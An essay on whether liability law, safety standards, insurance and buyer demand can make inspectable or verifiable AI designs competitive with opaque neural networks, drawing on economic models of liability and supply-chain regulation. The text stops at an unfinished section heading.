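# Can regulation, liability, insurance and buyers make safer AI designs competitive?

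## The competitiveness argument against safe-by-design AI, and the reply to it

The largest AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are circuits with billions of adjustable numbers. A training process tunes these numbers on huge collections of data until the outputs are good. Engineers can look at every number and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. Such a system is an opaque design, meaning that people cannot yet follow its internal workings well enough to predict its behaviour.

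A smaller body of research pursues safe-by-design architectures, in which builders choose a structure that lets people understand the system's behaviour, bound it or prove things about it, instead of correcting it after training. A loan-scoring formula with ten visible weights is inspectable, because a reader can see from the formula why an applicant failed. A railway signalling program is verifiable if it comes with a proof that it will never send two trains onto the same stretch of track, because an outsider can check conclusively that it meets its specification.

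One objection to research on safe-by-design AI is that even if it succeeds, the safer designs will go unused, because opaque systems that simply use more computing power will perform better and customers will buy those. The reply is that the winner depends on the selection environment, meaning the laws, liabilities, insurance terms and buyers' demands that determine which designs earn money and survive, and that people made this environment and can change it.

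### The bitter lesson

The objection gets much of its force from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin".

His first case is chess, where most researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search on special hardware. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, this time in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech-recognition competition in which systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Early computer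 vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks with very few built-in assumptions about images now do far better.

Sutton explains this pattern by how far ahead researchers plan. Over the length of one project, the available computing power looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build human knowledge into it, which works and pleases the researcher. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, and over a slightly longer period the built-in knowledge stops helping and starts to hinder progress. The breakthrough then comes from someone who scaled up search and learning. Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice, because working on one leaves less time for the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

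The essay says little about interpretability, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes how massively parallel chips allowed the field to move, over three decades, from efficient, interpretable algorithms based on expert knowledge to models that perform far better but are neither efficient nor interpretable.

### From the lesson to the argument

The competitiveness argument needs more than Sutton provides. Set out in full, it runs like this:

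1. In the long run, general methods that use more computing power perform best.
2. To make a system inspectable or verifiable, its builders must impose a structure that people can follow, and this limits what the system can gain from extra computing power.
3. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the performance gap grows.
4. Developers compete, and buyers choose the most performance for their money.
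5. Developers who choose the safer design therefore lose customers and then funding, and the systems that people actually use are opaque.

Sutton argues for step 1 and lends support to step 3, but step 2 is an addition to his argument. He objects to building in knowledge about the subject matter, such as what a grandmaster knows about pawn structure. A requirement that the finished system come in a checkable form is a different kind of constraint. Systems that combine deliberate structure with learning are at least possible. AlphaGo beat the human world champion at Go in 2017, and Stuart Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described it as a traditional game-playing program that explores a tree of possible moves, with neural networks choosing the branches and judging the positions. It is a weak counterexample to step 2 because the opaque parts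 did the judging, but its deliberate structure did not stop it from using a great deal of computation. Understanding how a network works inside can also help improve performance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that the discovery of a mechanism by which language models learn from the text in front of them directly influenced the design of a later architecture, Mamba. Step 2 is therefore an empirical claim about how much performance is lost by using safer structure, which experiments can measure.

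*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) presents a more general form of steps 4 and 5 by applying evolutionary theory to AI development. Natural selection needs variation among designs, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and different rates of spread. AI development meets all three conditions, and the paper argues that competition may then weaken human safety measures until the surviving designs are just the ones that spread. "Fitness" here means only how well a design spreads, which depends on its environment. In one of the paper's examples, Internet Explorer had an advantage because certain websites required it and users could not remove it. Both sides can cite this example, since favourable conditions kept the browser in use for years but Chrome eventually beat it.

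### The harm that the price leaves out

All of Sutton's examples are contests with a clear score, and a chess program's blunder hurts nobody outside the match. Commercial AI can harm outsiders, and step 4 relies on the unstated premise that its price reflects that harm. "The most performance for their money" refers to what buyers pay, which covers the seller's chips, electricity and salaries but need not cover harm to anyone else.

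The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an ordinary market failure. Firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. For example, if a system makes it possible to create sexual images of people without their consent, the harm to the victims is not included in the cost of the product. The report supports the competitiveness argument under present conditions, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

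A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the premise. Suppose that the opaque design earns its seller *A* more than the safer one, counting performance and production cost only. Suppose that it also causes *D* more expected harm to other people, and that the seller ends up paying a share *s* of that harm. The safer design is then the more profitable one when

*s* × *D* > *A*.

In the competitiveness argument, *s* is at or near zero, so the opaque design wins if it has any advantage at all. If *A* is 30 and *D* is 100, the same opaque design wins when sellers pay for a fifth of the harm and loses when they pay for half. But making sellers pay for more of the harm will not always make the safer design competitive. If *A* exceeds *D*, the opaque design wins even when its seller pays for all the harm. And if *A* keeps growing with computing power, a penalty that is large enough today may be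 too small in five years.

### Who makes the reply, and with what tools

Koen Holtman's *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) gives an early version of the reply that is explicitly about design. Holtman argued that regulators and other affected groups can demand particular architectures. If a regulator requires a company to explain to a job applicant how its software avoids unfair bias, the company often has to give up deep neural networks and use older techniques that auditors can follow. He also suggested why such demands sound unrealistic. A machine-learning researcher who is asked for a system that obeys the law will probably propose a research project on neural networks that read statutes. Meeting the demand then depends on solving an open problem, even though a hand-written rule system of a 1980s type could meet it now.

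The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly that races to the bottom on safety, which have been common in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and mining, end once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of their own safety practices. That is too confident as a general rule, and the essay itself includes a counterexample. Social media companies faced competitive pressure to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, but it was very hard to attribute particular harms to those algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

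Most versions of the reply rely on four forces. Mandates forbid the sale or use of systems that lack a required property. Liability lets injured people recover their losses from the firms responsible, which raises the *s* in the inequality. Insurance turns an uncertain future liability into a premium due now, and insurers could tie that premium to specific safety practices, as *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts they will for AI. Buyers can pay more for a safer system when its failures would cost them money. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), this gives the provider of an AI model a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge those customers more for access.

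Regulation, liability, insurance and buyers can each fail to make safer designs competitive. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that firms might respond to a charge on harmful AI activity by switching to less harmful alternatives, or might treat it as a fee and carry on as before. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that people will pay for safety as AI enters critical applications, but doubts that markets and institutions will adapt quickly enough to be relied on. The most serious objection comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which warned that competition puts pressure on regulators as well as companies, through lobbying and the fear of falling behind foreign rivals. If so, governments may not be free to change the laws that shape which designs are competitive.

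### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

The alignment tax is AI safety researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making the system safe, so it has no reason to deploy an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, a safe system does nothing useful, so the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI.

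According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax in an April 2020 talk. Developers and governments can pay it, which they may do because someone persuades them individually or, the entry adds, because they coordinate to pay as groups. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

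Work on safe-by-design architectures mostly tries to reduce the safety tax, the disadvantage of a safer design relative to a less safe alternative. The competitiveness argument is that this tax will stay high and that no firm will accept it alone. The reply is that a government can get firms to accept the tax, and can even shrink it without any progress in engineering by making the less safe alternative more expensive. Regulation and engineering also help each other, because a firm that must sell the safer design has a strong reason to make it cheaper. If the tax is near its maximum, though, a mandate would leave buyers with no product to buy.

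### Russell's proposal

Russell openly accepted that a safety requirement could leave the market without AI products. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI should follow the principle that already governs nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches: providers must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. He said of providers who cannot do so, "If that's not possible, so be it," and he would not exempt a system for being opaque.

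He proposed basic requirements for AI systems, with any system that violated them immediately removed from the market, possibly with fines. A system would fail if it copied itself, broke into other computer systems or defamed real people. He called systems that give guidance on biological weapons equally unacceptable. Providers would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies.

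These are rules about behaviour. Russell said nobody yet knew enough to require a particular design, as happens with standard nuclear plants. He hoped the threat of removal would push developers to study how to make AI predictable and controllable, that someone would eventually build a provably safe kind, and that governments would then mandate it. The first step looks the weakest. A firm under threat might just patch its opaque system until it passes, and Russell himself described the leading patches, such as further training on human ratings of answers, as "highly porous". Much depends on what counts as a demonstration, because opaque systems can stay on the market if a battery of tests is enough, whereas a legal requirement for proof might keep out every general-purpose system. Three years later, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* described the problem of credibly verifying that a model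 contains no dangerous mechanism as still "largely unsolved", even when the model is public.

### How much the reply claims

People who say that law can make safer designs competitive may mean any of three things, and the claims differ enormously in strength.

The modest claim is that safer designs can dominate particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A stronger claim is that they can supply a jurisdiction's whole market, with the sale of opaque systems banned there for any purpose. The strongest is that the most capable general AI systems anywhere can be safe by design.

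Success in particular uses does not show that safer designs can compete at the frontier. Hiring is a narrow task, a regulator can specify what a good explanation looks like, and older techniques work tolerably well. None of this is true of a general-purpose system. A developer that can't sell its opaque model for hiring can also sell it for many other uses and spend the revenue on building a larger one.

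Even if a safety rule binds every firm in a jurisdiction, firms can escape it by moving elsewhere. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that competition between countries is little cause for concern, because accidents mostly hurt the country that permits them. It also notes that nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. This reasoning is sound for local accidents, but it excludes military AI and does not hold for failures that cross borders.

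For frontier AI, even sympathetic writers propose measures that would be very hard to carry out. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* says that coordination could thwart selection but calls the coordination required "unprecedented". Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. He suggested working through the very few factories that can make advanced chips, so that future hardware would run only programs that come with a proof of their safety. He called the switch to such hardware "a huge lift".

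### Changed architecture and added safeguards

A second, equally damaging ambiguity is that "safer AI" can mean either a changed architecture or an added safeguard. In a changed architecture, the part that produces the outputs has a different structure, and the claim of safety rests on that structure. An added safeguard, such as an output filter, an audit, an extra round of training or a slower release, leaves the design as opaque as before.

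Holtman's own example is a borderline case. He describes an advertising system in which one module lists the possible ads, a set of hand-written legal rules removes the forbidden ones (gambling ads for minors, say), and a profit-seeking module chooses among the rest. The structure itself limits the system's behaviour on matters the rules cover, but on everything else the system is an ordinary profit maximizer with rules attached.

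The competitiveness argument applies only to changes in architecture. Its defenders can accept that law makes firms add safeguards, since an audited opaque network still gains from every new chip. Low estimates of how much safety measures hurt competitiveness therefore do little to rebut it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect that race by perhaps 1–2%, but those demands don't change the underlying design. The comparison of driverless-car companies in *AI as Normal Technology* has the same limitation. Waymo deployed cautiously and did well, Cruise deployed more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay's view that safety caused much of the difference is plausible, though four firms (the other is Tesla) are a small sample. The firms differed in how carefully they tested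 and deployed their cars, so the comparison doesn't show how a car with software that engineers could read would have competed with them.

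## Economic models of how liability and safety standards change which design a firm chooses

Economists who study accidents separate the chance of harm from its size, which turns the inequality in the previous section into something a firm could calculate. Suppose a firm can sell an opaque design that earns it *V* a year or an inspectable design that earns it *W*, counting performance and production cost only. The opaque design has a chance *p* of causing harm worth *h* in a given year, and the inspectable design has a smaller chance *q* of causing the same harm. If the firm expects to pay a share *s* of any harm, the opaque design leaves it with *V* − *s* × *p* × *h* and the inspectable design leaves it with *W* − *s* × *q* × *h*. It picks the inspectable design when

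*s* × (*p* − *q*) × *h* > *V* − *W*.

The left-hand side is the expected liability the firm avoids, and the right-hand side is the value it gives up. Only the difference between the two designs' accident rates matters, so accidents that both designs would cause equally often give the inspectable design no advantage.

The numbers in this example are made up. The opaque design is worth $10m a year and has a 2% chance of causing a $100m harm. The inspectable design is worth $9m a year and has a 0.5% chance of causing the same harm. The table shows what the firm expects to keep.

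| What the firm pays after an accident | Opaque design | Inspectable design | More profitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $9m | Opaque, by $1m |
| $30m, because it has no more | $9.4m | $8.85m | Opaque, by $0.55m |
| The full $100m | $8m | $8.5m | Inspectable, by $0.5m |

Full liability costs the opaque design an extra $1.5m a year, and the inspectable design gives up $1m of value, so the firm switches to the inspectable design when it expects to pay more than two thirds of the harm. It makes no difference why a firm expects to pay less than the full harm. A firm that can afford to pay in full, but whose victims can prove their case only half the time, expects to pay half the harm. It keeps the opaque design because it is $0.25m better off that way.

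### Strict liability and negligence

Whether a firm expects to pay for harm depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The standard economic comparison of the two rules is Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

In the basic model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a firm spends *x* on care, an accident causing harm *h* occurs with probability *p*(*x*), and the socially optimal level of care minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. A strictly liable firm bears this whole total, so it chooses the optimal level. A negligence rule leads to the same level if courts set their standard there, because a firm that falls short is liable for the whole harm and a firm that exceeds the standard gains nothing from the extra care.

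Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of activity. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who take every reasonable precaution still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe nothing for those accidents, so fares stay low and people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the accidents, and some passengers decide the ride isn't worth the price.

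Courts find it hard to judge a firm's choice of AI architecture, just as they find it hard to judge how many trips a taxi driver should make. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the journey was worth making. Shavell extends the point to any behaviour that a court cannot easily observe or evaluate, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Strict liability covers the behaviour that negligence misses, because the firm pays for the accident whether or not a court finds fault, and so has to weigh the costs and benefits of its choices itself.

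A court can find out fairly easily whether an AI company skipped a safety test that its competitors run. To decide that the company should have built a different kind of system, the court would have to estimate the accident rate and commercial value of a product that may never have existed. Those estimates get easier once a rival sells an inspectable system for the same job, so negligence law is least useful before then, when safer designs most need help entering the market.

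Suppose the firm in the example runs every test a court would expect, and the opaque design still has a 2% chance of causing harm. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing for that harm, so the opaque design would be worth $1m more than the inspectable one, the same as with no liability. If the court instead held that choosing the opaque design was itself careless, the opaque design would be worth $8m and the inspectable one $9m. This $1m advantage is twice what the inspectable design has under strict liability, because the firm would owe nothing for the accidents that the inspectable design still caused.

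Courts can also influence architecture indirectly. Shavell showed that when a court cannot control the amount of an activity, it should usually demand more care than would otherwise be ideal, partly because the burden discourages the activity. For AI, this would mean heavy testing duties for systems that nobody can read. If those duties cost the firm in the example over $1m a year more than the duties on an inspectable system, the firm would switch designs without any court ruling on architecture.

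Strict liability looks like the better tool for changing designs, but courts use it sparingly. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, writes that courts generally apply it only to activities that are uncommon and that are very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. He argues that courts are mistaken to require that the activity be uncommon. This requirement would be particularly awkward for AI, because strict liability would become harder to apply to opaque systems as more people used them.

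Under strict liability, victims have less reason to be careful if they always receive full compensation. This matters for AI because users can cause accidents too. Courts can deny compensation to careless victims, but Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can also get both sides' activity levels right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

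Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. In his example, a $1 precaution would have a 99% chance of preventing an otherwise certain $100 harm, but suing would cost the victim $200. The victim therefore won't sue, and the injurer has no financial reason to take the precaution. A firm whose AI system does a little damage to each of a million people could escape liability in the same way, even if the total damage is enormous.

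### When customers can see the risk

Liability matters less when the victims are the firm's own customers and they know how risky its product is. In another of Shavell's examples, diners know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning and weigh it along with the price of a meal. A careless restaurant loses business, so restaurants take proper care even if nobody can sue them. If diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, this incentive disappears. A restaurant that improves its kitchen can't charge more, because diners can't tell it apart from the others.

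Like the diners who know only the average, a company buying opaque AI may know that chatbots make mistakes but not which supplier's chatbot makes fewer. An inspectable design could earn a higher price by letting the company check, which would shrink *V* − *W* without any change in the law. This works only for harm to the buyer. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi had no say in the choice of software, so the taxi company's knowledge of the risk does not protect the pedestrian unless the company has to pay for the injury.

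### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it could owe more than its assets can cover, a problem Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. A strictly liable firm compares the cost of precautions with what it stands to lose, and it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. For example, a firm with $30m makes the same choice whether the possible harm is $100m or $10bn.

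Shavell also found that a negligence rule can keep a poorer firm careful. In the example, a firm under strict liability needs at least $66.7m at stake before it switches to the inspectable design, because switching reduces its chance of having to pay only from 2% to 0.5%. Under a negligence rule that treats the opaque design as careless, switching removes that chance entirely, so $50m at stake is enough. A firm with $30m stays with the opaque design under both rules. The negligence rule works only if courts can judge architecture, and strict liability is attractive largely because they can't.

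The largest AI developers could easily pay $100m, so for accidents of this size the problem mainly affects start-ups and small companies that build products on other firms' models, though a catastrophe could make it a problem for every firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other reasons why a firm might discount a large loss, including the hope of a government bailout and founders' overconfidence. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in finding gaps that insurance might fill, but both effects fit the choice condition, since an expected bailout lowers *s* and an overconfident founder underestimates *p*.

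### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, to cover what he calls uninsurable risk. Some AI disasters would be so large that no firm or insurer could pay for them, and the worst might leave no working court to order payment. Ordinary liability therefore gives firms no reason to prevent the part of a disaster they could never pay for. Weil would have courts collect the money before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add damages for the disaster the developer risked, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

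To extend the example, again with made-up numbers, suppose that the opaque design also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100bn catastrophe, and that the inspectable design has a 1 in 40,000 chance. The expected catastrophic harm is $10m a year for the opaque design and $2.5m for the inspectable one. To make the developer pay for this expected harm through the $100m accidents, a court would have to add $500m in punitive damages to each one, for a total of $600m per accident.

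Now suppose the inspectable design is worth only $7m, so choosing it means giving up $3m a year. Compensation alone is no longer enough to make the firm switch, because switching avoids only $1.5m of expected liability. With punitive damages, switching avoids $9m and leaves the firm $6m better off. A real advantage of Weil's proposal is that it can change the choice of design even when the performance gap is too large for ordinary liability to do so.

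The proposal reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not solve it. A firm would need $600m, rather than $100bn, to face the full cost of the risk, and in this example it would switch designs if it had more than $200m to lose. But the firm with $30m pays $30m whatever the court orders, so punitive damages have no effect on it. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, so that an insurer could help pay damages that the firm cannot afford.

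It is also unclear whether smaller accidents would happen before a catastrophe. If a system behaves well until it is able to do enormous harm, courts may have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. Courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer might also reduce its liability by patching the faults that cause small accidents without addressing the underlying danger, in which case punitive damages would lead to more safeguards on the same opaque design.

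### How a weak standard can lower safety

In the economic models discussed so far, a single firm chooses the design and pays for the harm. In practice, one company often builds a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for medicine, law or customer service. A safety standard may apply to the company that builds the model, to the firms that adapt it or to both, and choosing badly among these options can do harm.

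*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and one specialist. The regulator announces its minimum standards, and the two firms then agree how to split the revenue. The provider brings the technology up to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

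In the simplest version of the model, the product earns 1 unit of revenue for each unit of safety. If the provider brings safety to *g*, the specialist raises it to *f*, and they split the revenue equally, then their profits are

provider: *f*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *f*/2 − (*f* − *g*)².

With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 and the finished product has a safety of 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, which is slightly below the product's current safety. The provider now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it can stop investing in safety. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit, and the finished product's safety falls to 0.49. The table gives the results of the equations with an equal split.

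| Minimum standard | Safety from the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule, the finished product's safety still falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, though, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, and the worst of them lowers it by about a quarter. A standard above 0.5 cannot lower safety, because it forces the specialist to exceed the unregulated level. They prove that for every version of this simple game in which both firms get a share of the revenue, there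 is some weak standard that lowers safety.

The last row shows that standards for both firms double the product's safety and raise both firms' profits. Each firm gains when the other invests in safety, because a safer product brings in more revenue for both. Without regulation, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to invest more, since the specialist in particular would save money by doing less once the provider had finished. The regulator makes both promises binding. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

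Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Weak standards aimed mainly at the specialist backfired in these games too. Further simulations varied whether safety work makes performance work cheaper or more expensive. When safety work made performance work cheaper and both firms faced standards, the firms exceeded the required level of safety. When it made performance work more expensive, the firms invested less in performance.

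When only the specialist faced a safety standard in those simulations, the provider consistently invested in performance alone and left safety to the specialist. This works against safe-by-design AI, because the provider chooses the architecture, and a specialist who receives a finished model can do little except add safeguards.

### A model in which the standard does not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, reaches a different conclusion about weak standards. It models one provider and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers and suffer when it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

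Firms buy safety in this model by collecting training data. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training, *b* measures how expensive the errors are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. Both the provider and the agency can add to *N*, though the provider's data is less useful for any particular agency's work.

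The provider first invests in safety, then negotiates access fees with the agencies. The agencies then decide how much safety data to add, and finally compete for customers. Each agency has a target for *N*, the point beyond which more data would cost more than it saves. If the provider supplies less than this, the agency makes up the difference.

The models disagree about backfiring mostly because they differ on whether others make up for a provider's safety cuts without a standard. In Laufer and colleagues' simple game, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 to safety however little the provider has done, so a provider that cuts back gets a less safe product and loses revenue. A standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the agencies would make up the shortfall anyway, so a standard below their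 target changes nothing. A standard above it raises safety.

The timing of the negotiations also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms settle the revenue split before the provider invests, so the provider can invest less without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the provider invests, and a provider that has invested too little in safety gets a lower fee because the agencies have more work left to do. A stricter standard for the agencies makes the provider invest at least as much as before, because the agencies will pay more for a model that reduces the work of complying.

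The more realistic version probably varies by industry. A large bank might have its own target for chatbot errors and the staff to reach it. A two-person start-up might do only what the rules require, in which case a weak standard for start-ups would be risky.

Even without backfiring, the provider may invest too little, because one improvement to its model helps every agency but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately. A minimum standard for the provider can fix this underinvestment without making the chatbots safer. If the agencies are still adding data of their own, a small increase in the provider's safety work leads them to add less, and the finished chatbots are exactly as safe as before. The industry saves money, but the public gets no extra protection until the provider's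 standard alone takes safety past the agencies' target.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also considers making the provider liable. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody changes how much they invest. This result depends on everyone being able to pay damages. If an agency is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes, moving its liability to a rich provider gives the provider a new reason to prevent harm, because it will have to pay for it. If the law adds new liability, investment rises when better training can prevent most of the accidents. When training can't prevent them, investment may fall because the liability makes the business less profitable.

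### What the models can and cannot show

Models like these are good at disproving general claims. The choice condition shows that an opaque design can be better and cheaper and still lose. The judgment-proof problem shows that a strict liability law can fail to change what a firm builds, and Laufer and colleagues show that a safety standard can make a product less safe. The models don't show how often these outcomes occur, which requires measurement and statistics.

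Firms in the two supply-chain models decide how much safety to buy, but they cannot switch to another architecture. The models' results therefore apply most directly to added safeguards, though they also show which firm in the chain has a reason to care about safety.

Both models also have only one provider, so they leave out the race between developers that the competitiveness argument depends on. An appendix to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests that competition between providers would lower fees without changing investment in safety, but it assumes that customers find it hard to switch providers. A developer who fears losing the whole market to a faster rival might behave very differently.

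*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. It also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that always work and fines large enough to deter cheating. These simplifications are reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, but for a frontier model they leave out most of what regulators worry about, including whether an auditor could detect a dangerous fault in a system whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

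The hardest number to estimate in the choice condition is the difference between the two designs' accident rates. Opacity makes this harder, because it is difficult to estimate how often a system will fail without understanding how it works. In the illustrative example, the inspectable design is more profitable under full liability because it cuts the annual chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points. If the true reduction were 1 point, the two designs would be equally profitable. If it were smaller, the opaque design would be more profitable even if its owner paid in full for every accident.

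## Whether a legal penalty can offset an advantage that grows with computing power

In the running example, the opaque design earns $10m a year and the inspectable design earns $9m. Full liability made the inspectable design the better choice by $0.5m. But if the bitter lesson is right, the opaque design's $1m advantage will grow. If that advantage doubles every year and the difference in liability stays at $1.5m, the opaque design will be the better choice after one year, when its advantage reaches $2m.

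The opaque system's expected harm may grow along with its earnings advantage. If it earns more because twice as many people use it, it will probably cause about twice as many accidents, and the inspectable design stays ahead as long as earnings and accidents grow at the same rate. But the opaque system could also earn more because it has become better at its job, and a better system may make fewer mistakes. Its extra liability would then shrink while its earnings advantage grew.

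Even if harm grows as fast as the advantage, a firm's liability stops growing once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. In the table, the harm from one accident either stays at $100m or doubles every year, and the last column is for a firm with only $400m to lose.

| Year | Opaque design's advantage | Liability difference, constant harm | Liability difference, doubling harm | Doubling harm, firm with $400m |
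|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1m | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| 1 | $2m | $1.5m | $3m | $3m |
| 2 | $4m | $1.5m | $6m | $6m |
| 3 | $8m | $1.5m | $12m | $6m |

The firm in the last column goes back to the opaque design in year three. So the objection holds for any charge with a fixed dollar value. A charge that rises with harm can continue to offset the advantage, but only if harm grows as fast as the advantage and firms can still pay the charge.

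### Rising charges and bans

A government could raise the charge as the advantage grows. Suppose it replaces liability with a tax on the opaque design's earnings. For the inspectable design to be more profitable, the tax rate would have to exceed 10% now, 47% in year three and 99% in year ten, when it would effectively be a ban.

An outright ban works however large the gap is, because a firm earns nothing from an opaque design it can't sell. But a firm that obeys the ban loses the gap, so it could profitably spend up to $1m a year now, and up to $8m a year by year three, on evading the ban or getting it repealed.

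American AI companies already have an argument for repeal, which is that regulation will hand the lead to China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European style regulations". Industry lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI told President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Most of the rules under discussion were far milder than a ban on these companies' main product.

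A ban also becomes harder to justify as the gap grows. If harm stays constant, a ban in year three gives up $8m of value to prevent $1.5m of expected harm. If a developer pays for all the harm it causes and still prefers the opaque design, economists would usually conclude that the design is worth having. The case for a ban then depends on harms that the charge doesn't cover, such as catastrophes too large for any firm to pay for.

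### Technologies that improve with use

The growing advantage of opaque designs, which the objection attributes to the designs themselves, may partly reflect an early lead, because many technologies improve as people use them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this process and finds that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best one.

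An earlier version, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mechanism. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable the more it sells. Suppose the first kind initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each sale adds 0.1 to the value of the technology sold. Once B is more than 20 sales ahead, these buyers choose it too and A never sells again, so the winner depends on the order in which buyers happened to arrive.

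Arthur suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars this way. Petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than their steam rivals. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine could match a conventional car on weight and fuel cost. Such claims are hard to check, because nobody developed the losing technology for another seventy years. According to the account of path dependence on FindLaw, lock-in in this sense requires that a better alternative lost. Showing lock-in in AI would therefore require evidence that inspectable designs could have performed well with similar investment.

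Lock-in only partly supports the reply. Arthur concluded that it is "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", because the leading technology's advantage grows with every sale. In his model, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, but a large one can switch the whole market to it. This supports the objection that a modest fixed charge will fail. But it also implies that a large enough charge or subsidy could be temporary, because the safer design's advantage would then grow with each sale.

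Lock-in need not be total, either. Two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s because the mule, though less efficient, could spin a wider range of cotton. Inspectable AI could similarly survive among customers with an unusual need for it.

### How the US Navy helped to choose the civilian reactor

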